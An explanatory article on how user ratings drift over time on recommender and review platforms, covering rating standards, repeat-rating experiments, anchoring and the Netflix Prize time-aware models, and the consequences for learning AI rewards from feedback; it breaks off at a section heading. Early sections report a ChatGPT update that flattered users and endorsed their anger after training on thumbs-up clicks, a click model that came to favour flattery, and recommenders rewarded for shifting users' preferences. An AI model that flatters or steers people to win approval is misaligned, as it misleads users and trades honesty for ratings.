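# How user ratings drift over time on recommender and review platforms, and what this means for learning reward from them

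## What a star rating records and why it can change

A star rating is a number, usually from one to five, that a person gives to a film, product, meal, driver or host after trying it. Websites and apps treat these numbers as a measure of how good people found the thing, but the way people rate can change. The same viewer may give three stars to a middling film this year and four to an equally middling one two years later, and on many marketplaces the average score has climbed for years. Rating drift is any change over time in the score that the same rater gives to comparable items, whatever its cause. It becomes a problem when people combine old and new ratings, as engineers of recommender systems do, and as AI developers do when they train on feedback gathered over a long period.

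### What people use ratings for

Recommender systems use ratings to predict what a person will like. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) describes the usual technique, collaborative filtering, which needs only past behaviour. If people who scored films as you did also loved one you have not seen, the system predicts that you will score it highly. YouTube applies a version of this to satisfaction surveys, which ask some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only videos rated four or five as time well spent. Because few people answer, it has also trained a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded.

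Review sites help shoppers who cannot judge a product before buying it. In *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, Janssen and Ribar (2025) study one such site, Vivino, where drinkers rate wines for one another.

On marketplaces that connect strangers, ratings also have to keep people honest. Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* explains this with a simple game. A buyer values an item at $25, the price is $15, and shipping costs the seller $5. An honest seller ships and earns $10, while an opportunist keeps the $15 without shipping. If the two will meet only once, the buyer should pay only when the probability p that the seller is honest satisfies 10p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p must be at least 0.6. If a second sale is possible, an opportunist who ships the first item earns $10 and keeps the chance to cheat for $15 later. This is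 better than cheating at once if a dollar next month is worth more than a third of a dollar today. When ratings are public, cheating one buyer can also lose the seller sales to buyers they have never dealt with. A driver can likewise lose work because of a passenger's rating, whereas a viewer's rating of a film mostly affects the viewer's own recommendations.

AI developers also use human feedback to train their systems. They fit a function, called a learned reward, to the feedback and use it to score a system's outputs during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 the company added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside several other changes. The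 updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company judged that the user feedback had probably amplified the problem.

Graded feedback can also serve as a reward. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations with chatbots and used a language model to check each user's next message for signs of approval or complaint. About 82% of a sample of these messages carried no clear feedback, and only 1% were plainly positive. Filtering left 186,000 responses with grades from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward for a new response is its expected grade. Another language model trained with this reward improved at mathematics, following instructions and creative writing.

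Feedback of this kind reflects more than the quality of the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to improve chatbots already in public use, found that users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when saying thank you or good night, so a model of their clicks came to favour flattery. The project did not train directly on this model's scores, but used them as one of several measures for ranking candidate responses.

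### A measurement equation

It helps to write down what goes into a rating. For one rater and one item at date t,

rating = b(t) + c(t) · x(t) + noise.

Here x(t) is satisfaction, or how good the rater found the item. The platform never observes x(t), which is set to zero for an ordinary item. The rater's leniency, b(t), is the number of stars an ordinary item gets. The spread of the rater's scores, c(t), is the number of stars that one more unit of satisfaction adds. Noise is variation with no pattern, such as a slip of the thumb. Together, b and c make up the rating standard, the rule by which a rater turns satisfaction into stars. A rater with a lower standard gives more stars for the same satisfaction.

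Take a severe viewer with b = 2 and c = 1. A film she likes somewhat more than most, at x = 1, gets 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 stars. Two years later she watches it again, enjoys it exactly as much, and gives it 4, because she has become more lenient and b is now 3. A wider spread would have produced the same 4 stars, and so would a real increase in her enjoyment. Her scores for other films are what separate these explanations:

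| What changed | This film | Another film she likes as much (x = 1) | An ordinary film (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| More lenient (b = 3) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wider spread (c = 2) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Enjoys this film more (x = 2) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The table works only if her enjoyment of the other films did not change, which is a big assumption. If she came to enjoy every film one unit more, each score would rise by c stars. A rise of c in her leniency would have the same effect, so distinguishing the two requires evidence beyond her ratings, however many she gives.

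Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, did so for surveys of happiness. They asked about 3,350 online workers to rate things whose true answer should be the same for everybody, such as the darkness of a circle. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a straight-line transformation of everyone else's, so two numbers, a "shifter" and a "stretcher", were enough to describe a person. These correspond to b and c. When the researchers retested people after a median of seven weeks, roughly half of the variation between people in the shifter had persisted, compared with nearly 90% for the stretcher. Leniency (the shifter) therefore seems less stable than the stretcher, at least on a 0–100 slider.

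The straight line is an approximation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) reports experiments in which people departed from it only mildly, and reanalyses more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on wellbeing. The direction of an effect almost always stayed the same, but comparisons of effect sizes did not hold up well. Star scales add a cruder distortion because they allow only a few values and stop at five, so a good meal and the best meal of someone's life can get the same score. Peng and colleagues avoid assuming equal steps between grades, as does *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which fits rewards to people's ratings of robot behaviour. That is sensible, but it doesn't correct for changing standards, because a 4 from a lenient year still outranks a 3 from a strict one.

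There is good reason to let b and c depend on the date. *Hidden Markov Models for Longitudinal Rating Data with Dynamic Response Styles* (2021) allows the way a respondent uses the scale to switch between surveys, and Koren's model of Netflix ratings gives each user a leniency and a spread that can vary from day to day.

### Why a recorded score moves

Sometimes satisfaction itself has changed. In Koren's example of a taste change, a fan of psychological thrillers becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later and no longer enjoys the old favourites. The item can also change. If a restaurant loses its cook and the soup gets worse, diners whose tastes have stayed the same give it fewer stars. Wine changes in the bottle. Janssen and Ribar point out that vintage port can improve for many years while Beaujolais Nouveau is best drunk at once, although most of the wines on Vivino do not get better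 with age.

Better matching raises average ratings without changing anyone's opinion of any item. Once a bookseller knows a reader's taste, the reader stops buying novels she would have hated, so her average rating rises even though she would rate any given book the same as before.

When a user's rating standard changes, b or c changes but satisfaction does not. Someone who gave a meal five stars at twenty may give the same meal three stars after ten years of eating out, while enjoying it no less. The standard can also change quickly. Koren told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the way he rates films today "can be very different from how I rate them even tomorrow."

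Pressure on raters can also change the stars they give without changing their private opinion. For example, a passenger whose driver missed two turnings may still give five stars because four might get the driver into trouble. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) argue in *Reputation inflation* that this reluctance to do harm pushes raters towards above-average scores, which raises the average and therefore the score the next rater feels obliged to give. They use "reputation inflation" to mean a rise in public scores without a matching rise in satisfaction. Some raters also give higher scores because they fear retaliation. Tadelis describes a period when eBay sellers answered bad feedback with bad feedback of their own, usually within a day.

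The interface affects ratings because people respond to the question as it is presented. If an app changes the label beside five stars from "superb" to "loved it", someone who adored a silly comedy can now give it all five. Koren suggests this kind of relabelling as a possible reason for a jump in Netflix ratings in early 2004. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023), a study of how people rate remote meetings, gives experimental support for the general point. With stars, more than four in five answers were fives. When the researchers replaced the stars with worded options, most of them shades of positive, the answers spread out more.

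An average rating can also change because different people or different items are included in it, which is called a composition effect. Imagine a café whose regulars always give 3 stars and whose tourists always give 5. With equal numbers of each, its average is 4. In August, three quarters of the raters are tourists and the average rises to 4.5, though nobody has changed their mind and the coffee is the same. The mix also depends on who chooses to leave a rating. Tadelis reports that more than 80% of buyers left feedback in eBay's early days and about 65% did in 2016. A composition effect can also occur within a single account, when one member of a household takes over the rating from another.

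These causes usually occur together. According to *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026), five-star prompts cut the response rate to a third in a test inside Netflix's product. A company that replaces stars with a like button therefore changes both the rating scale and who rates at the same time.

### Taste change and a changed standard

Of these distinctions, the one between a change in taste and a change in standard matters most to anyone building a system on ratings. The builders want viewers to be satisfied, and they use stars to estimate satisfaction. When a viewer's taste moves from thrillers to crime dramas, her satisfaction x changes for many films, and a system that keeps offering thrillers should change what it recommends. When only her standard changes, x stays the same for every film. For any b and any positive c, the film with the highest rating b + cx also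 has the highest x, so the best film for her is the same under either standard. The builders should then change how they estimate x from her stars, but still recommend the films with the highest x.

Engineers who mistake a change in her taste for a change in her standard will adjust her ratings to remove it and keep recommending thrillers. If they instead mistake a more lenient standard for a change in taste, they will conclude that whatever she rated in her lenient period was better.

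Researchers in education and health had the same problem decades ago. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, but said in interviews that it had helped them. Howard's team suspected that the participants had become stricter about what counts as dogmatic. Their remedy was to ask people, after the course, to rate again how dogmatic they had been before it, so that both ratings were based on the same standard.

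*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* reviews later work on patients' reports of their own health. This work separates recalibration (new internal standards), which is close to a changed rating standard, from reprioritization (a change in which parts of life matter most), which is close to a change in taste. It also recognises that people can redefine what they are judging, which doesn't fit neatly into either category. For example, a new parent might start scoring films by whether the children sat still. Raters can't always tell whether their standard or their taste has changed. After fifty good restaurants, a diner may be unable to say whether the canteen gives less pleasure or just gets fewer stars.

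The rule that a system's aim should follow a user's taste needs a condition, because the system may have caused the taste to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) asks whether an AI system should serve a person's past, present or future preferences when those preferences change. It argues that common ways of training recommenders and fitting rewards most closely resemble objectives that reward a system for influencing what its users want. If a viewer comes to prefer crime dramas on her own, the system should adapt to her new taste. If the system steered her towards them because they are easier to supply, it is much less clear that it should count her new ratings as a success.

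The standard error measure for rating models, root mean squared error (RMSE), doesn't separate these effects from a user's preferences. RMSE is the typical size of a prediction error in stars, so lower is better. It is the square root of the average squared gap between actual and predicted ratings. Four predictions that miss by 0, 1, 1 and 2 stars have an RMSE of √(6/4), about 1.22, which is above the average miss of 1 because squaring gives large errors extra weight. The actual ratings in this calculation include b and c, so a model can lower its RMSE by correctly predicting that a generous rater will be generous, without getting better at predicting which film she would enjoy.

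## Experiments in which people rate the same items again

Researchers can estimate how much of a rating is noise by asking people to rate the same item twice. If the two scores differ, the person's opinion or standard may have changed, or one of the scores may have been partly accidental. A single pair of ratings can't show which of these happened, but many pairs can help narrow down the explanation.

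### Two ratings of the same film

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes an early film recommender run by email at the research company Bellcore. Each user received a list of 500 films and rated the ones they had seen on a scale of 1 to 10. Six weeks after people first used the service, the researchers asked 100 of them to rate the same list again, and 22 did. Three sent ratings identical to their first set, which the researchers assumed were copies and excluded. For the remaining 19, the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.83.

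A correlation of 1 means that the second ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the first, and 0 means that they have no such relation. If opinions have not changed and the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation equals the test-retest reliability, which is the share of variation in ratings that repeats when the same people rate the same items again. Under those assumptions, about 83% of the variation in the Bellcore ratings repeated and 17% was noise. The figure may be too high for the average user, because people who volunteer to go through 500 titles twice are probably more careful than most. Memory could also have raised it, since someone who remembers giving *Alien* an 8 can write 8 again without thinking about the film.

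Cosley and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2003, with 212 people. When people rated a film again without seeing a predicted rating, they gave the same score as before 60% of the time, and the correlation between their old and new scores was 0.70.

Cosley's team used only films that people had placed near the middle of the scale, and that choice lowers a correlation by itself. Reliability is V / (V + N), where V is the variance of people's real opinions of the films and N is the variance of the noise. With V = 1 and N = 0.2, reliability is 1 / 1.2, or 0.83. If leaving out the films that people loved or hated reduces V to 0.5 and the noise stays the same, reliability drops to 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71. The choice of films could therefore account for the whole gap between the two studies, so the gap doesn't show that these raters were less careful than Hill's.

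### A third rating separates noise from changed opinions

When people rate the same items only twice, a correlation below 1 between the two sets of ratings could come from noise, changed opinions or both. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) therefore asked 118 people to rate 100 films in three trials. A third trial helps separate the two causes because noise lowers the correlation between any two trials by the same factor, however long the gap, whereas changes of opinion add up over time.

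The method goes back to the sociologist David Heise, who published it in 1969. Let ρ be the reliability, the same in every trial, and let s₁₂ be the stability between trials 1 and 2, meaning the correlation that the two sets of ratings would have if there were no noise. The observed correlation is then r₁₂ = ρ · s₁₂, and likewise for the other pairs of trials. Heise's method also assumes that changes between trials 1 and 2 do not help to predict changes between trials 2 and 3, so that s₁₃ = s₁₂ · s₂₃. The stabilities then cancel:

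ρ = r₁₂ · r₂₃ / r₁₃

The three correlations were r₁₂ = 0.8986, r₂₃ = 0.9028 and r₁₃ = 0.8783, which give

- reliability: 0.8986 × 0.9028 / 0.8783 = 0.924
- stability from trial 1 to trial 2: r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.973
- stability from trial 2 to trial 3: r₁₃ / r₁₂ = 0.977
- stability from trial 1 to trial 3: 0.973 × 0.977 = 0.951

So about 8% of the variation within a trial was noise, and people's underlying ratings hardly moved between trials.

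The split between noise and change is sensitive to small errors in the correlations, so three decimal places overstate its precision. Suppose people partly remembered their answers from one trial to the next but had forgotten their first answers by the third trial, and this memory raised r₁₂ and r₂₃ by just 0.02 each. Without that effect, the same formulas would give a reliability of 0.883 and a stability from first to third trial of 0.995, and almost everything that looked like a change of opinion would have been noise. Opinions were very stable either way, but the data can't show whether they changed a little or not at all.

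People repeated their extreme ratings more consistently than their mild ones, and ratings of 2 and 3 stars were the least consistent. This makes sense if most slips move a rating by a single star. A viewer who adored a film is unlikely to give it 4 stars, while one who found it passable may hesitate between 2 and 3.

Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver also found that people were more consistent when the list placed films they rated alike close together. One plausible reason is that people judge each film against the ones just before it, so a decent comedy may look better after five dreadful ones than after five classics. If so, part of the change between a person's two scores for a film depends on which films preceded it, and a site that reorders its rating page could accidentally shift people's scores.

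The researchers measured RMSEs of 0.557 to 0.8156 stars between sets of ratings that the same people gave the same films. For comparison, if 60% of ratings stayed the same and the other 40% moved by exactly one star, the RMSE would be √0.4, or about 0.63.

Repeat ratings can also make the data more reliable. In *Rate it again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) used them to clean the data before training a recommender on it, which made its predictions significantly more accurate. They also measured the gains from repeating only some of the ratings, since users won't re-rate everything they have seen.

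### The magic barrier

If people rate the same item differently on different occasions, no recommender can predict their ratings perfectly. Hill and colleagues worked out a limit from their own experiment, in which first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.83. Both ratings are noisy measures of the person's opinion, and the noise in each lowers the correlation. A perfect estimate of the opinion would have no noise of its own, so its correlation with the ratings would be higher, at √0.83, or 0.91. The correlation with users' ratings was 0.62 for the Bellcore recommender's predictions and 0.22 for the ratings of two nationally known film critics.

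By 2004, progress in predicting ratings seemed to have stalled. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) noted that many new algorithms had an average error of about 0.73 points on a five-point scale, and that older ones did about as well when carefully tuned. The paper raised the possibility that the field was reaching a "magic barrier", where the natural variability of ratings prevents further gains, and cited Hill's experiment in support.

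The barrier is the RMSE of a predictor that knows the average score each person would give each film if they could rate it many times. This predictor still misses each rating by that rating's noise, so its RMSE is the square root of the average noise variance. A person's two ratings of the same film both contain noise, so if opinions have not changed, the variance of the difference between them is twice the noise variance. Dividing the RMSE between trials by √2 therefore estimates the barrier. For the range that Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver measured, the estimate is between 0.39 and 0.58 stars.

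Those figures don't show how much the winners of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, could have improved on their RMSE of about 0.86. The 118 participants were different people rating a different selection of films, in an experiment instead of at home, and several members of a household may share one Netflix account. Noise also varies widely from person to person. According to *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017), many users are quite consistent and a few are very inconsistent, so the barrier depends on how many inconsistent users a dataset contains. In the spring of 2011, 306 users of the film site Moviepilot rated films from their own profiles a second time. Those whose original scores varied little within a genre or other category of film tended to be more consistent.

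Another reason is that what counts as noise depends on the information available to the predictor. Suppose a viewer is half a star more generous on Saturday than she was on Tuesday. Someone who compares only her two ratings of one film will treat the difference as noise, but a model that also uses her other Saturday ratings can adjust its prediction for her generosity that day. If the noise variance is 0.25, the barrier is √0.25, or 0.5 stars. If day effects account for 0.09 of that variance and a model predicts them perfectly, its barrier falls to √0.16, or 0.4 stars. A repeat-rating experiment therefore gives no firm limit for models that use the date.

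Noise also makes it hard to tell which of two good recommenders is better. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* argues that once several systems have errors below the barrier, asking everyone to rate again would very likely change their ranking, and that systems become harder to tell apart as they improve. More ratings from each user would help, but slowly, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. *Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining* (2017) estimated that determining a recommender's true RMSE would take at least 1,000 ratings of the same item from every user, which is impractical to collect.

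### Showing people a predicted rating

Cosley's team also showed people a predicted rating while they rated a film again. The researchers created some false predictions by raising or lowering the person's earlier rating by one point. People tended to give higher ratings when they saw a raised prediction and lower ratings when they saw a lowered one. Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull towards a number the person has just seen.

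Those people were remembering films they had seen before the experiment, and a vague memory may be easy to sway. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether the pull survives when the experience is fresh. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known television comedy, and told most of them that a recommender system expected them to rate it 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. Some saw this number before the episode and some after it. Another group saw it beforehand, with a warning that the system was at an early stage and its prediction tentative. The average ratings were:

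| When people saw the number | Shown 1.5 | Shown 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, with the warning | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no number gave the episode 3.22 on average. Among people who got the warning, the difference was small enough to be chance, so trust in the system seems to matter.

The researchers then repeated the test with a working recommender and 197 new participants. Ratings averaged 0.40 points above the recommender's actual predictions when the researchers inflated the predictions shown by 1.5 points, and 0.12 points below when they lowered them by the same amount. Showing accurate predictions made no detectable difference compared with showing none.

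A last experiment used jokes, so that each of 61 people could see many distorted predictions, off by between −1.5 and +1.5 points. Their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point of distortion. The relationship was roughly linear, with no threshold below which distortion had no effect.

It is debatable whether anchoring changes how much people enjoy things or only the ratings they give. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), describes an anchor for the viewer's "constructed preference", which suggests that the liking itself changes. But people who saw the number only after the episode shifted their ratings about as much as those who saw it before. For those who saw it afterwards, the number can't have affected their enjoyment while they were watching, and the 2011 paper itself suggests that the effect arises when people settle on an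 answer. This looks more like a change in the rating than in satisfaction, although people may also have come to remember the episode as better or worse than it was.

Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If seeing the prediction raises her rating by 0.35 stars on average, she gives 3.35, and the system's error falls from 1 star to 0.65 even though its prediction is no better. Anchoring can also look like rating drift. If a site starts displaying predictions, or its predictions become higher, ratings will rise even if satisfaction does not change.

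*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later set of experiments by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that showing a predicted rating as a graphic biased people less than showing it as a number, but every display they tried left some bias. Correcting the ratings afterwards worked poorly in *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, probably because the bias varies so much between users and between items. The researchers recommend avoiding the bias when people give their ratings, which could mean hiding the prediction until the person has answered.

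### People who judge AI answers twice

AI developers rely on similar human judgments, and a few recent projects have asked the same people to repeat them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is about chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two answers to one of their own questions, one written with access to such memories and one without. They chose the answer they preferred and said whether it was slightly or much better. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This resembles the finding that people repeat extreme film ratings most consistently, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

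A person who agrees with herself on only 68% of repeats can still be giving her usual answer 80% of the time. Suppose we ignore answers of "about the same" and she picks the answer she usually prefers with probability p each time. She agrees with herself if she picks it both times or neither time, so the probability of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

Learned rewards have a magic barrier for the same reason. The project trained and tested its reward model only on the pairs where people had called one answer much better, because their other choices were so unstable. On those pairs, a perfect predictor would be right between 74% and 85% of the time. The higher figure applies if every pair is equally hard to judge, and the lower one if people are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest. The project's model was right 72.8% of the time, so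 it may have been close to the limit, but ten people are too few to be sure.

Ratings seem to be more stable when the question has a more factual answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they scored some pairs again with the responses in reverse order, and their judgments were highly stable. The study also included pairs of identical responses. People gave these the top score in all 16 cases in the first round and 15 of 16 in the second, so they were evidently paying attention.

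*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports much worse consistency in existing data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training an AI system with a learned reward. It counts how often one person scored two similar prompts and responses at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100, the typical person did so on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated. In another dataset, PluriHarms, it was about a third. Some of these differences may be sensible, because the items were not identical and a small change of wording can turn a good answer into a bad one. The figures can't replace proper repeat tests, but they are a reason to run them on such datasets.

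### Why these experiments can't detect slow drift

All of these experiments measure how much people's ratings vary over days, weeks or months. The usual statistics are poorly suited to measuring drift over years. If everybody became half a star more generous between two trials, and the top of the scale did not limit any ratings, the correlation between the trials would not change. Heise's formulas would give a stability of 1 if nothing else had changed. Researchers would have to compare the average ratings to detect the shift.

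Even then, the shift would be tiny. If people became more generous by 0.1 stars a year, or half a star in five years, their ratings would rise by about 0.012 stars over the six weeks of Hill's experiment. Suppose each person's general leniency also differs by about 0.2 stars, up or down, between one session and another. Asking people to rate more films won't average this out, because it affects all of a person's ratings in a session. Only adding more people will help, and it would take about 1,200 just for the drift to be as large as the margin of error, ten times as many as Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver had.

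A longer gap makes the drift larger and easier to detect. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver went back to 36 people after seven months, but by the same estimate the drift would still be only about 0.06 stars, slightly less than the margin of error for a group that size. After five years, people would be rating a distant memory of a film, and if they watched it again first, their taste might have changed as well as their standard. The records of large platforms cover far more people over several years, but their users rarely rate the same film twice.

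## The Netflix Prize models that let users and films change over time

When people rate each film only once, researchers can look for drift by comparing each score with the one they would expect from the film's reputation and the person's habits. If someone's scores stay above expectation for months, their standard or their enjoyment has probably changed. This method needs a great many dated ratings, and the best-known collection comes from the Netflix Prize.

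### The data and the contest

In October 2006, Netflix released 100,480,507 dated ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. The ratings run to the end of 2005. Koren dates the first to 31 December 1999, while Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, say collection began in October 1998. Customers rated about 208 films on average, but five rated more than 10,000 and many rated fewer than five. Almost 99% of possible customer-film pairs have no rating. Netflix deleted or altered some ratings and dates to protect customers' privacy, so the dates are not perfectly reliable.

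Netflix offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions had an RMSE at least 10% below that of its own recommender, Cinematch. It set aside each customer's last nine ratings, or fewer for people with a short history, and split them at random into three sets. Contestants could see the scores in one set and had to predict those in the other two. Netflix published each team's RMSE on one of these two, the quiz set, and kept the other to decide the winner. Because the test ratings came last, contestants had to predict each person's later scores from mostly earlier ones.

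Predicting each film's average score for every user gave an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz set. Cinematch achieved 0.9514, and the winning entry, submitted in July 2009 by Koren's team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, achieved 0.8554. The entry combined the predictions of hundreds of models. A rival team's entry tied with it on the final test but arrived 20 minutes later.

### Baseline and match

Koren predicts a rating by adding two parts. The first is the baseline, which depends on the user's general leniency and the film's general reputation. Suppose the average rating of all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 stars more than average, and Joe is a critical viewer who usually gives 0.3 stars less. The baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. In symbols, it is

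μ + b_u + b_i,

where μ is the overall average, b_u is the adjustment for user u and b_i is the adjustment for film i.

If only a few people have rated a film, their average may be far from its real reputation. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes a simple safeguard, which is to add up how far each rating is above or below μ and divide by the number of ratings plus 25. Five ratings each one star above μ give a film an adjustment of 5/30, or 0.17 stars. With 5,000 such ratings, the adjustment is 5,000/5,025, or almost a full star. The main models use a similar safeguard, a penalty on large adjustments.

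The second part of the prediction is how well the film matches the user, which Koren estimates with matrix factorization. The ratings form a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and most of its cells are blank. Matrix factorization describes each film by a short list of numbers, called factors, and each user by a list of the same length, then uses the two lists to fill in any cell. One of a film's numbers might indicate how much action it contains, and the matching number for a user would indicate how much she likes action.

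The model calculates the match by multiplying each of the film's numbers by the user's corresponding number and adding the results. If *Titanic* has 1.0 for romance and 0.2 for action, and Joe has −0.4 for romance and 0.5 for action, the match is 1.0 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3. This lowers the prediction for Joe from 3.9 to 3.6 stars.

The computer learns from the ratings which qualities to measure. It starts with arbitrary numbers, predicts the known ratings one by one, and after each error adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. Some of the resulting factors have an obvious meaning, such as comedy versus drama, but others have no meaning that people can recognise.

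### A baseline that changes over time

Koren first lets each film's reputation change. For example, an older film may become more popular when one of its actors appears in a new film. He divides the six years into 30 periods of about ten weeks and gives each film a separate adjustment for each period, in addition to its permanent one. A wide range of other period lengths worked about equally well.

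Most users give too few ratings for this approach to work for them. To capture gradual drift, Koren adds just one number per user, α_u, which he multiplies by

dev_u(t) = ±|t − t_u|^0.4.

t_u is the average date of the user's ratings, and |t − t_u| is the distance from it in days. The sign is plus for later dates and minus for earlier ones. If α_u is 0.02, the user is about 0.13 stars (0.02 × 100^0.4) more generous 100 days after her average date and about 0.32 stars more generous after 1,000 days. A tenfold increase in time therefore multiplies the drift by only two and a half. Koren calls this a linear trend because the drift is proportional to α_u, although it is not a straight line over time. The curve is steepest around the user's average date, but there is no reason to think that people's standards change fastest then. He chose the exponent, 0.4, because it gave the best predictions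 on held-out data.

Koren next adds a day effect, a separate adjustment for each user on each day they rated films. He had noticed that the ratings someone gives in a single day tend to cluster around one value. Users rated films on 40 days on average, so the model needs about 40 of these adjustments for a typical user, each based on around five ratings.

Finally, Koren lets the spread of each user's scores change, by multiplying the film's adjustment by a number c_u(t) that can also vary from day to day. If Joe's spread is 1.4, the half-star advantage of *Titanic* becomes 0.7 stars for him and his baseline rises from 3.9 to 4.1. The spread in this model affects only the film's general reputation, so it does not stretch the effect of Joe's dislike of romance. The complete baseline is

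μ + b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_{u,t} + (b_i + b_{i,Bin(t)}) · c_u(t),

where b_{u,t} is the day effect and b_{i,Bin(t)} is the film's adjustment for the ten-week period. Each addition made the predictions more accurate:

| Baseline | RMSE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.9799 | – |
| With film periods | 0.9771 | 0.0028 |
| With linear user trend | 0.9731 | 0.0040 |
| With day effect | 0.9605 | 0.0126 |
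| With changing spread | 0.9555 | 0.0050 |
| *Cinematch, for comparison* | 0.9514 | – |

The day effect accounts for just over half of the total reduction. Gradual drift in users' leniency matters much less, at least for predicting ratings in this dataset. Koren also tried replacing the linear trend with a more flexible curve. This lowered the RMSE from 0.9731 to 0.9714 without day effects, but only from 0.9605 to 0.9603 with them, which suggests that the curve's advantage came mostly from following short-lived changes.

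The final baseline is nearly as accurate as Cinematch, even though it contains nothing about which kinds of film a user likes. It would rank the films almost the same way for everyone, so it is of little use for personal recommendations.

Koren also looked for regular patterns, such as lower ratings on certain days of the week, but found none that usefully improved predictions. A reader commenting on the blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009) objected that average ratings on Netflix were visibly lower on Mondays. Both could be right. If everyone gave 0.03 stars less on Mondays, the dip would be clear in an average of millions of ratings, but correcting for it would lower the RMSE by less than 0.0001.

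### What a day effect may reflect

Koren suggests three explanations for day effects. A user may be in a good or bad mood, her ratings on a given day may influence one another, or someone else in the household may be using the account. The second explanation fits the repeat-rating experiments, in which people rated more consistently when similar films were close together in the list.

The third explanation is that several people share an account, and nobody's standard changes. Suppose a father who usually gives 3 stars shares an account with a daughter who usually gives 5, and they rate films on alternate days. A static baseline predicts about 4 stars every time and is always one star off. Day effects of −1 and +1 would correct this, but a researcher who took them for mood swings would be wrong, because they reflect which person was rating that day.

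The user trend is just as ambiguous, because growing leniency, greater enjoyment of films in general and a new person using the account would all produce the same trend. The improvement in RMSE is good evidence that ratings shift over time, but it can't show why.

### Tastes that change over time

Koren's full model, timeSVD++, adds changing tastes to the changing baseline. It builds on the simpler models SVD, which adds matrix factorization to the static baseline, and SVD++, which also takes into account which films each person chose to rate. Someone who has rated 30 horror films probably has some interest in horror, whatever scores she gave them.

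In timeSVD++, each of the user's factors has the same three parts as her leniency: a permanent value, a gradual trend and an adjustment for each day. Joe's number for romance could therefore rise slowly from −0.4 to 0.1 over several years. The films' factors stay fixed, because a film's content does not change. Koren compared the three models using different numbers of factors:

| Number of factors | SVD | SVD++ | timeSVD++ |
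|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9140 | 0.9131 | 0.8971 |
| 20 | 0.9074 | 0.9032 | 0.8891 |
| 50 | 0.9046 | 0.8952 | 0.8824 |
| 100 | 0.9025 | 0.8924 | 0.8805 |
| 200 | 0.9009 | 0.8911 | 0.8799 |

The timeSVD++ model was more accurate with 10 factors than SVD was with 200, and with 20 factors it was more accurate than SVD++ with 200. Modelling change over time therefore improved accuracy more than using many more factors to describe users and films.

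The table doesn't show how much of this gain came from changing tastes, because timeSVD++ also lets leniency and film reputations change. Daily changes in taste, at least, seem to have mattered little. Koren's account of the winning entry includes a version with 200 factors that let tastes drift gradually but not change from day to day. Its RMSE was 0.8814, close to the 0.8799 of the version that allowed daily changes, although their baselines also differed slightly.

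Daily tastes are also very hard to estimate. With 50 factors and 40 days of ratings, the model needs 50 × (1 + 1 + 40) = 2,100 numbers to describe an average user's tastes, about ten times the number of films she has rated. The penalty on large values keeps most of these numbers close to zero unless several ratings support the same change. An individual user's daily numbers are therefore not a reliable record of what she felt like watching.

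### How many films a user rates in one day

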